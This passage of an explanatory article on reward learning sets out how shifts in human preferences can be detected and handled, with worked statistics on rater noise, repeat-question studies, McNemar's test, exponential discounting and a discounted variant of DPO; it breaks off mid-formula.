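# Detecting shifts in human preferences during reward learning

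## Reward learning and the assumption that preferences stay still

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or actions, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes people like better. Reward learning suits tasks where success is easy to recognize but hard to define. For example, most people can say which of two answers they would rather receive, even though nobody has a formula for a tactful answer.

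In the most common version of reward learning, people called raters judge which of two options is better. Engineers train a reward model on these comparisons to score outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. A second training stage then pushes a chatbot or robot toward outputs with high scores. Together, the two stages are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Nearly all work on reward learning treats people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the general practice as fitting one static reward function and training a system to maximize it, and calls the assumption that preferences are fixed unrealistic.

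### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which they had no reward formula. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. Three processes ran in parallel: the robot practiced using the current reward estimate, the software chose new pairs of clips to show, and it refitted the reward model to the person's answers.

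The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a rater picks A. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. The formula can also be used to infer the gap from a rater's choices. If a rater picks A 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap affects the probability, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

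Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's answer. If the model gave A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. The training program adjusts the rewards to reduce the sum of the penalties.

The Bradley–Terry formula is a convenience more than a theory of the mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a messier process and does not imply that human values really are single numbers. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which does not fit the formula at all, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among its known violations. The shape of the curve does have some psychological support. In the drift-diffusion model,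 a standard account of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until they stop and choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that this model reduces to Bradley–Terry when one ignores how long the person took.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss is otherwise the Bradley–Terry loss, computed over a fixed set of comparisons.

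### From actions to a reward

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Here the usual tool is the softmax choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option c from a set C rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For example, a commuter might value three routes home at 2, 1 and 0.

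| β | Best route | Middle route | Worst route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

At β = 0 the commuter chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always take the best route. When an action has consequences many steps later, the model replaces the immediate reward with the total reward expected to follow from the action.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a wide range of feedback fits this formula. A comparison is a choice between two options, and with β = 1 the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. A demonstration is a choice from all the behaviors the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between that and leaving it running. They also derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for good enough. Among all patterns of choice whose average reward falls short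 of the best by a given amount, softmax is the most random, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead derives the formula from axioms, which include the requirement that adding an irrelevant option not change the odds between the others. For example, at β = 1 the commuter favors the best route over the middle one by 2.7 to 1, whether or not the worst route is open.

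β and the rewards appear only as a product, so doubling β and halving every reward produces the same choices. This means we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) observes that researchers often fix β at a rule-of-thumb value. When they do, any change in how carefully the person chooses appears as a change in the estimated rewards.

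### Where the assumption enters

Given a choice model, a system can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighting each candidate reward function by the probability of the latest choice under that function. Suppose the commuter has a fast route and a scenic one, and the system considers two candidates, one in which the commuter values speed (fast route worth 1, scenic 0) and one in which the commuter values scenery (the reverse). With β = 1, each fast trip multiplies the odds in favor of speed by 2.7, and each scenic trip divides them by 2.7. After seven fast trips and three scenic ones, the odds in favor of speed are about 55 to 1.

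The odds are 55 to 1 regardless of the order of the trips. Three scenic trips scattered through the fortnight look like whim, while three in a row at the end might mean that the commuter has changed their mind. The calculation treats both cases alike because it multiplies one factor per observation, every factor refers to the same reward function, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Maximum-likelihood fitting of a reward model works the same way, except that it minimizes a sum of penalties instead of multiplying factors. Shuffling or deleting the dates doesn't change that sum.

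The assumption of fixed preferences lies in pooling all the feedback into one likelihood, so no one can remove it by deleting a line of code.

Consider a rater who prefers A 70% of the time in the first half of the data and 30% of the time in the second. If each half has 100 comparisons, A wins 100 out of 200, so the pooled estimate is 50%, a reward gap of zero. A rater who was indifferent throughout would produce the same estimate. But this rater's reward gap was +0.85 in the first half and −0.85 in the second, so the estimate is wrong about both halves.

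More data of the same kind does not help. With 20,000 comparisons, the estimate would still be 50%, but with a much narrower margin of error. If the change comes three-quarters of the way through, the pooled estimate is 60%, which suggests a preference for A rather than indifference. A system acting on that estimate will keep supplying A to someone who now prefers B.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) write in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that changes in preference over time "appear as label noise." The allowance for error that makes these models usable also lets contradictions go undetected. A model with no noise would treat each answer as a hard constraint, and a single reversal would force the rewards of A and B to be exactly equal. With noise, the reversal adds a moderate penalty and training continues.

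The assumption can fail during data collection or after it. In the same book, Lambert mentions raters whose preferences shift as they work through a long run of examples that the training procedure treats as independent. His lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* adds that preferences keep drifting after labeling ends, which is a problem when labels are collected once and used for training repeatedly. Those labels may be consistent with each other but reflect preferences that the raters no longer hold.

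### Kinds of shift

A preference shift is a change over time in the reward function that best describes what a person or group wants. Three patterns of shift matter here because each affects the usefulness of old evidence differently.

An abrupt shift happens at a single moment, the change point. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Her statements after the change point are all equally good evidence of what she wants now, and her earlier ones are out of date.

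When preferences shift gradually, old answers become outdated little by little, with no clear point separating them from current ones. For example, people tend to grow fonder of what they see often. *costs v rewards v preferences*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, lists this among several everyday effects that complicate measuring preferences. A special case is the person who is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone whose estimate of their own reward approaches a fixed true value, with the accumulated error growing more slowly than the number of steps. The average error therefore shrinks toward zero, and the misleading choices are the early ones.

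In a recurring shift, preferences return to an earlier state. Happiness tends to return to a baseline after circumstances change, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation, and tastes can follow the seasons or the working week. When earlier preferences return, old evidence may reflect them better than recent evidence, and a system that discarded the old evidence has to learn those preferences again.

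All three can produce the 50% in the worked example. A steady slide from 70% to 30% averages to 50%, and so does a weekly alternation between the two. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pooled number alone whether preferences changed, or how.

### Four things that look like a shift

Dates alone do not settle the matter either, because a stream of answers can change while everyone's preferences stay put.

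The most obvious cause is random error. People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, and short records exaggerate the effect. Someone who steadily prefers A 70% of the time will choose A five times or fewer in about 15% of batches of ten answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however close the options are, because people make slips even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the better clip is never above 95%. For moral judgments, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in someone's reasoning from changes caused by lapses of attention, cognitive biases or other arbitrary factors.

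A change of raters can reproduce the worked example exactly, even if no one's preferences change. This happens if one person who prefers A 70% of the time labels the first half and another who prefers A 30% of the time labels the second. If their labels are mixed together from the start, the two look like one indifferent person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that comparisons of two options cannot, by themselves, recover the hidden types of rater in such a mixture; doing so takes rankings of three or more. Son and colleagues count changes in the makeup of the audience among the causes of preference shift. That is fair when the population a system serves has changed, but misleading when a company has only switched labeling contractors, because the users' preferences are the same as before.

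Rater care and instructions can also change. Less care amounts to a lower β, and halving β turns a 70% preference for A into a 60% one. Carelessness alone pulls answers toward an even split without reversing them, but new instructions can reverse them. For the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues told raters to reward passing as many cars as possible, while for a variant called "even mode" they told them to favor staying level with the other cars. The same rater should therefore give opposite answers about the same two clips. Commercial projects also revise their guidance as they go. Lambert describes contracts in which teams use the first weeks of data to calibrate the task and expect to discard much of it. He adds that the effect of small changes to the labeling interface is not well studied.

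Finally, the outputs being rated may change, and in RLHF they normally do, because raters are judging a system that is still learning. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. One resulting Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The raters' idea of good play had not changed, but the early clips had not covered all of it. For their Atari games, the team kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight when the clips changed. This early case of discarding old feedback was not a response to changing preferences.

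### The price of forgetting

The obvious remedy for stale evidence is to discard answers from before a certain date or give older answers less weight. Using less history makes the estimate respond faster to real change but makes it noisier the rest of the time. If a rater prefers A 70% of the time, 200 comparisons estimate that figure to within about 6 percentage points, while 20 comparisons estimate it only to within about 20. But after an abrupt shift, a record of the latest 20 answers needs only 20 new ones to replace all those given before the shift, while a record of the latest 200 needs 200.

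A system that must report changes in preferences faces a similar tradeoff. If it reacts to small changes, it will raise false alarms, which are reports of a shift when none has happened. If it waits for stronger evidence, it increases the detection delay, which is the amount of feedback that arrives between a real shift and the alarm. The right balance depends on how fast preferences change compared with how noisy the answers are, and a short memory has no benefit when preferences barely change.

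## Measuring how much repeated judgments vary

How much history a system should keep depends on how noisy the answers are, so the first step is to measure the noise. The most direct way is to ask repeat questions, which show a rater the same comparison again later to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a rater picks A in March and B in April. The reversal is weak evidence of a changed preference if this rater reverses one answer in three over a single afternoon, but it deserves attention if they reverse only one in fifty.

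Measuring how much a rater's judgments vary requires repeated judgments from the same rater, because two people can disagree with each other while each gives the same answer every time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Krippendorff in separating stability (a rater's agreement with themselves) from reproducibility (agreement between raters) and accuracy (agreement with a known standard). The standard measure of stability is a test–retest check, in which raters judge some of the same items again after a delay. This takes time and money. A cheaper check looks for cycles in a rater's comparisons, which reveal inconsistency but don't show how often an answer changes from week to week.

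In widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed two less common datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one of them, PRISM, a rater scored an identical exchange (a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help) 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, and the 44 identical repeats they examined can't show how often raters are inconsistent, because they selected only repeats with gaps of at least 15 points. In their broader count of near-duplicate items rated by the same person, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM differed by 15 points or more.

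Using repeats to filter out unreliable raters can change the estimated preference as well as the noise. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A team that tightens its filter halfway through a project may therefore create an apparent shift in preferences.

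### Designing repeat questions

Repeated questions should be hard to recognize, because a rater who remembers an earlier answer may give it again to be consistent, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When a pair was repeated, the software randomly swapped the patients between left and right and reordered the rows of medical and personal details.

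Swapping sides also exposes careless raters. Someone who always clicks the left-hand option looks perfectly consistent if the sides stay fixed, but agrees with themselves only about half the time if the sides are random.

The delay between repeats matters because preferences have little time to change in twenty minutes, so disagreement within a session is mostly noise. Disagreement between sessions combines noise with any real change. Suppose raters reverse 12% of their answers within a session and 20% between sessions a month apart. Noise accounts for 12 points, leaving 8 points to explain. Without the repeats within a session, researchers couldn't tell how much of the 20% was noise.

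Researchers choose when to repeat a judgment based on what they want to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each person's labels for the same texts before and after the main labeling job to capture the effect of doing the job. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes repeating judgments after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. On a five-point scale, the ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on what people were judging.

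Designers should choose the repeat questions at random, or at least without looking at the first answers. Suppose a rater has a stable 80% chance of picking A on each question. If designers repeat only the questions on which the rater picked B, about 80% of the answers will switch to A, which would look like a strong shift toward A even though the rater hasn't changed.

Random error can also look like preference change in psychologists' free-choice experiments, where people rank some objects, choose between two of them and then rank them all again. Chosen objects tend to rise in the second ranking, and researchers took this as evidence that choosing changes people's minds. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) describes Chen and Risen's objection that the choice is itself evidence of what the person already preferred, so random error around a fixed ranking would produce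 the same rise. Their remedy was a control group that gave both rankings before making the choice.

The repeats should include easy and hard questions, since a single average can hide a large difference between them. Raters will also tolerate only so many repeats. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) observes that repeated choices help people learn what they prefer, but that too many tire them and make their answers less accurate.

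### Repeated choices about kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons between patients per session. They analyzed 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session. In the second study, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86–88% of the time when opinion was divided. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six.

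People's answers were less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict. Some of these people may have been indifferent, with no change in how they decided. Misclicks explain little of the variation, since the second study had a confirmation step and people went back to change an answer in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't explain it either, because on the divisive comparisons people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one.

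Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and measured how often two models of the same person made the same prediction. In the second study, the average for one type of model was 79.6%, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arose because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule that never made mistakes, models fitted to different sessions made the same prediction only 88.6% of the time. The remaining gap of 9 points is evidence of inconsistency, but not necessarily of changing preferences, because a person with fixed preferences who made occasional mistakes would also score below 88.6%.

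Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise in November 2025 with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, life expectancy gained and past violent crimes. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two with the most tradeoffs, four features favored each patient.

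Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a stability of 80%. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often on harder ones. Stability was also lower among people who weighed many features and among those who took longer to answer, though the link with response time was weaker.

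This score has two weaknesses as a measure of change. It ignores order, so a person who picks A five times and then B five times scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates. It also overstates stability for people who saw each scenario only a few times, because their usual answer comes from the same few responses being scored. Someone who answers six showings by coin flip scores about 66% on average, when the true figure is 50%.

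The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 answers from each session. The researchers fitted a model to each session, had both models predict 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected their agreement for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, their chance-corrected agreement is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This correlation is weak, and the time gap accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation in ranks. It is still better evidence that preferences shifted than the repeated judgments alone, because random error at a constant rate would make the models disagree by the same amount at every gap.

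### Four groups and several explanations

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure, so "stable" means more stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeats | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one | Preferences settling, or mental fatigue |
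| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same narrowing, from a more complex start | Preferences settling, or mental fatigue |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features, with little change | Preferences not yet formed, or deliberately complex judgments |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with large changes in their weights | Each case judged afresh, or random answers |

In the last group, the correlation between session number and accumulated change in weights was 0.74, but the measure adds up squared changes since the first session, so it can only rise. Random answers would also make the fitted weights vary between sessions. The comparison with the other groups, whose weights changed less, is better evidence of changing weights than the correlation.

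These differences affect how well a reward model can do. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry neural network on each person's answers, its average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When they trained a version of GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's answers together, the difference was only 5 percentage points, but this pooled model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups.

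Much of the 16-point gap may be unavoidable, since no model can predict random reversals. The researchers came closer to measuring change by training a model on a single session and testing it on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with distance from the training session in three of the four cases, and the increase in the fourth just missed statistical significance. A person with fixed preferences and constant noise would be equally hard to predict in every later session.

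Even so, the study cannot show why anyone changed. Someone who relies more and more on one feature may have worked out what matters to them or may just be tired, and the choices look the same in both cases. Deciding which of these changes an AI system ought to follow requires knowing the reason. Asking people why they changed would be only a partial solution. Among participants who finished all five sessions, those with the most stable answers had the largest gap between the importance they said they gave each feature and the importance inferred from their choices. They reported using more features than they seemed to use. The study also lasted only days, so larger changes might appear over months, and it asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, so doctors might behave differently.

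### From disagreement to an error rate

Studies that ask people to judge the same chatbot answers twice are smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, where one response in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%).

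| First answer | Same side three days later | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and probably wider because the comparisons come from just ten people. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

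A disagreement rate of 32% does not mean that 32% of answers are wrong. Suppose each person has a fixed preference on every question and gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e, independently each time. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake. This can happen in two ways, each with probability e(1 − e), so

$$2e(1-e) = 0.32$$

The solutions are e = 0.2 and e = 0.8. Since a mistake is by definition the less common answer, the error rate is 20%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

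This conversion matters when comparing studies that report different measures. Keswani and colleagues' figure of 6–20% is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one, so it corresponds to e. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same question would disagree about 11–32% of the time. The hardest kidney scenarios (reported as 20%) therefore look about as noisy as the chatbot responses (reported as 32%). *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) cites a consistency of 75–85% for repeated choices between risky options. If that means agreement between pairs of answers, the error rate is about 8–15%.

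The error rate also limits how accurate a reward model can be. A model that always predicts the person's real preference is wrong only when the answer it is compared with is a mistake, whereas two answers can disagree because of a mistake in either one. The ceiling on the model's accuracy is therefore higher than the rate of repeat agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. Under the same assumptions, 73.9% agreement implies an error rate of 15%, so the ceiling would be about 85%.

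These assumptions may well be wrong. The least plausible is a constant error rate, since people are much more consistent on easy questions. Solving the equation separately gives an error rate of about 29% for slight preferences and 15% for strong ones. The average is 21%, so the single figure of 20% summarizes these 75 comparisons fairly well but is a poor estimate for any particular one.

Mistakes may not be independent either. If raters remember their first answer, or make the same misreading twice, their answers will agree too often and the estimate of e will be too low. This study's scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 disagreements may be moves to a tie. The equation cannot represent these because it allows only two possible answers.

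Finally, some of the changes may be real. If one preference in ten had reversed during the three days, an error rate of about 16% would produce the same 32% disagreement as a 20% error rate with no real change, so the total alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because a higher error rate means that a system needs more answers before it can confirm a shift.

### Telling a shift from balanced flipping

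The direction of the changes is informative as well as their total, because changes in the two directions should roughly balance if preferences are fixed. Suppose raters compare short answers with long ones, and one rater picks the short answer 80% of the time. The chance of picking short and then long is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the chance of picking long and then short is 0.2 × 0.8, also 16%. The two chances are equal whatever the probability of picking short, so the balance doesn't depend on the constant error rate assumed above and holds even when some questions are much harder than others.

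McNemar's test checks whether the balance holds. Let b be the number of answers that change from long to short and c the number that change from short to long. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose 200 repeats produce 40 changed answers, as follows:

| | Later: short | Later: long |
|---|---|---|
| **First: short** | 80 | 10 |
| **First: long** | 30 | 80 |

The split is 30–10, so the statistic is 20²/40, or 10. The 160 unchanged answers do not affect the statistic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 10 or more about 0.2% of the time, so this split is good evidence of a move toward short answers. With a 21–19 split, the statistic is 2²/40, or 0.1, and a value at least that large would occur about 75% of the time by chance. Both cases have a 20% rate of changed answers, but only the 30–10 split suggests a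 shift.

With 40 changed answers, the split must be 27–13 or more lopsided to pass the 5% threshold. Small shifts can therefore go unnoticed, and loosening the threshold to catch them produces more false alarms.

Whoever runs the test has to define the direction of a flip by content, such as from the longer answer to the shorter one, and should do so before looking at the results. "Left to right" or "A to B" is useless when software assigns the labels at random, because a real move toward short answers would then split evenly between the two directions. If half the raters come to prefer short answers and the other half long ones, the flips may balance exactly, though disagreement between sessions should then exceed disagreement within them. The usual threshold also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful when 200 repeats come from ten people.

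A lopsided split doesn't prove that preferences changed. Fatigue, new instructions or a software fault that swaps answers could produce one too.

In a study of writing style, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two coauthors read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers and mark the ones that annoyed them. They worried that reading so many would make the annotators easier to annoy, so they repeated some items. In each of two batches, they took 40 items from early in an annotator's list and showed them again later under new identifiers, without the earlier labels, for a total of 80 repeats per person.

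One annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label. The second changed two items to "annoying" and none from it. The 3.84 threshold is unreliable with so few changes to or from "annoying", so the researchers used an exact version of McNemar's test. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) is 1 for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second.

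These results are weak evidence that the annotators stayed the same. Even though both changes went in the same direction, the p-value is 0.5, and getting below 0.05 would take at least six changes, all in one direction. Zamaraeva and colleagues also report that the second annotator found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotator labeled on a different day. The rise across the whole sequence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the rate was flat within each batch. The hidden repeats could not show whether the annotator had changed between batches, because each item was repeated within its own batch. Repeating some items from the first batch in the second would have tested for this.

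## Giving recent feedback more weight

When a record contains answers from before and after a preference shift, a reward model fitted to all of them equally won't match the person's current preferences. Giving recent answers more weight than old ones can reduce this error, even if the system doesn't detect the shift.

Suppose a rater picks A over B 70% of the time for 950 comparisons. Then their preference changes, and over the next 50 comparisons they pick A only 40% of the time. The system has all 1,000 answers and must estimate the current share, 0.4, without knowing that anything has changed. On average, pooling everything gives

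$$\frac{950 \times 0.7 + 50 \times 0.4}{1000} = 0.685$$

The standard error is only about 0.015, so the estimate looks precise, but it is off by nearly 0.3 and points to the wrong option.

### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window gives equal weight to a fixed number of the latest answers and ignores the rest. In the example, a window of 200 still contains 150 answers from before the shift, so it gives 0.625 on average, which also favors A. Windows of 50 and 20 are both right on average, but the smaller one is noisier. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or 0.07, for a window of 50 and 0.11 for a window of 20. A majority of the last 50 answers wrongly favors A about 6% of the time, compared with about 13% for the last 20.

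Exponential discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of its age. An answer that is k steps old has weight γᵏ. With a long record, the weights add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The half-life, which is the age at which an answer has lost half its weight, is ln 0.5/ln γ. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give an equally noisy average. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

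$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.95, the total weight is 20, the half-life is 13.5 comparisons and the effective sample size is 39. The standard error is about 0.08, but using the total weight as the sample size would wrongly give 0.11. In the example, answers from before the shift have 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of the weight and raise the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.42.

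| γ | Total weight | Half-life | Effective sample size | Average estimate in the example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 6.6 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 39 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 199 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The third method is to restart, which means discarding all earlier answers at a chosen moment and learning again. A restart exactly at the shift would leave the system with the 50 relevant answers, but restarts on a fixed schedule rarely coincide with a shift. If the system restarts after every 100 comparisons, then just before the restart at comparison 1,000, half of its answers are out of date and its average estimate is 0.55. Five comparisons after that restart, it has only five answers and a standard error of 0.22. Restarts therefore work best when something, such as a statistical test for a change, signals the right moment.

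After an abrupt shift, discounting reacts faster at first than an equally noisy window but takes longer to adjust fully. A window of 39 comparisons is as noisy as a discount factor of γ = 0.95. Twenty comparisons after a drop from 0.7 to 0.4, the window's average estimate is still 0.15 too high, while the discounted one is 0.11 too high. After 39 comparisons, the window has no old answers left, but the discounted estimate is still 0.04 too high on average.

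Under a steady drift, both estimates lag by the same amount. The lag is the average age of the evidence, which is 19 comparisons for both, multiplied by the speed of the drift. If the share preferring A falls by 0.001 per comparison, both estimates are 0.019 too high. At γ = 0.99 the lag would be 0.099, about three times the standard error.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a step. If γ applies per comparison, a month without answers leaves the weights unchanged, whereas if it applies per day, older answers lose weight during that month. Suppose γ is 0.95 per day and a rater answers one question a day, so that each new answer normally carries 5% of the total weight. After a 30-day break, the next answer carries 19%. Applying γ per day makes sense if preferences change between questions.

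None of these methods suits a recurring shift. If preferences differ at weekends, then on Saturday all three still give more weight to Friday's answers than to last Saturday's.

### The best memory depends on the date of the shift

The window of 50 does best in the example because the shift happened 50 comparisons ago. The next table shows each method's typical error for shifts at different times, measured as the root-mean-square error, which combines systematic error and noise.

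| Answers used | Shift 20 comparisons ago | Shift 50 ago | Shift 200 ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Last 50 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Last 200 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| All 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The window of 20 has the same error in all three columns because it never contains an outdated answer. In each column, the best window reaches back exactly to the shift. The discounted estimate is never the best, but it avoids the large errors of a window that is too long, so discounting is a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know when a shift might have happened.

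Discounting still makes the estimate noisier when preferences haven't changed. If a rater has picked A 70% of the time throughout, the standard error is 0.015 when all 1,000 answers count equally and 0.07, about five times as much, when γ = 0.95. A system could run several discount factors and use whichever has recently predicted new answers best, but just after a shift it has few new answers to judge them by. Another option is to use a test for change to set the length of the window.

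### Adding a discount to DPO

The example involves estimating only one number, but a language model has to learn preferences across many prompts. Son and colleagues adapted DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, to give older comparisons less weight. They published the method, called non-stationary DPO, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The method starts by attaching a date to every comparison. In the dated Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response a to response a′ for prompt x at time t is

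$$P(a \succ a' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual model with a reward function that can differ at each time step.

Estimating a separate reward function for every step would take far too much data. The method estimates only the reward function for the present, time T, and gives each old comparison a smaller penalty for disagreeing with it:

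$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big)$$

Here aᵢ is the response the rater preferred. Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps earlier has about a thirteenth of that weight. The loss treats the older comparison as weak evidence about current preferences and does not model how preferences changed in between.

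The last step substitutes in DPO's definition of reward, which is based on the language model's probabilities. The result is the ordinary DPO loss with a weight on each comparison, so it takes no more computation than ordinary DPO. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

### How much forgetting the theory recommends

Son and colleagues divide the error in the fitted parameters into learning error and tracking error. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy answers, and it would exist even if preferences never changed. Tracking error comes from old answers that reflect old preferences. In the running example with γ = 0.95, the learning error is the standard error of 0.08, and the tracking error is the 0.02 by which old answers raise the estimate. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error.

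To limit the tracking part, the theory needs some limit on how much preferences move. It uses a variation budget B, an upper limit on the total distance that the true preference parameters θ travel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert_2 \le B$$

The budget limits the total amount of change, which can come as one large jump or many small steps. A preference that changes and then changes back uses twice as much of the budget as one that changes once. In the running example, the reward gap between A and B moves from +0.85 to −0.41, which requires a budget of about 1.25.

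In the May 2025 version of the paper, the recommended discount factor is

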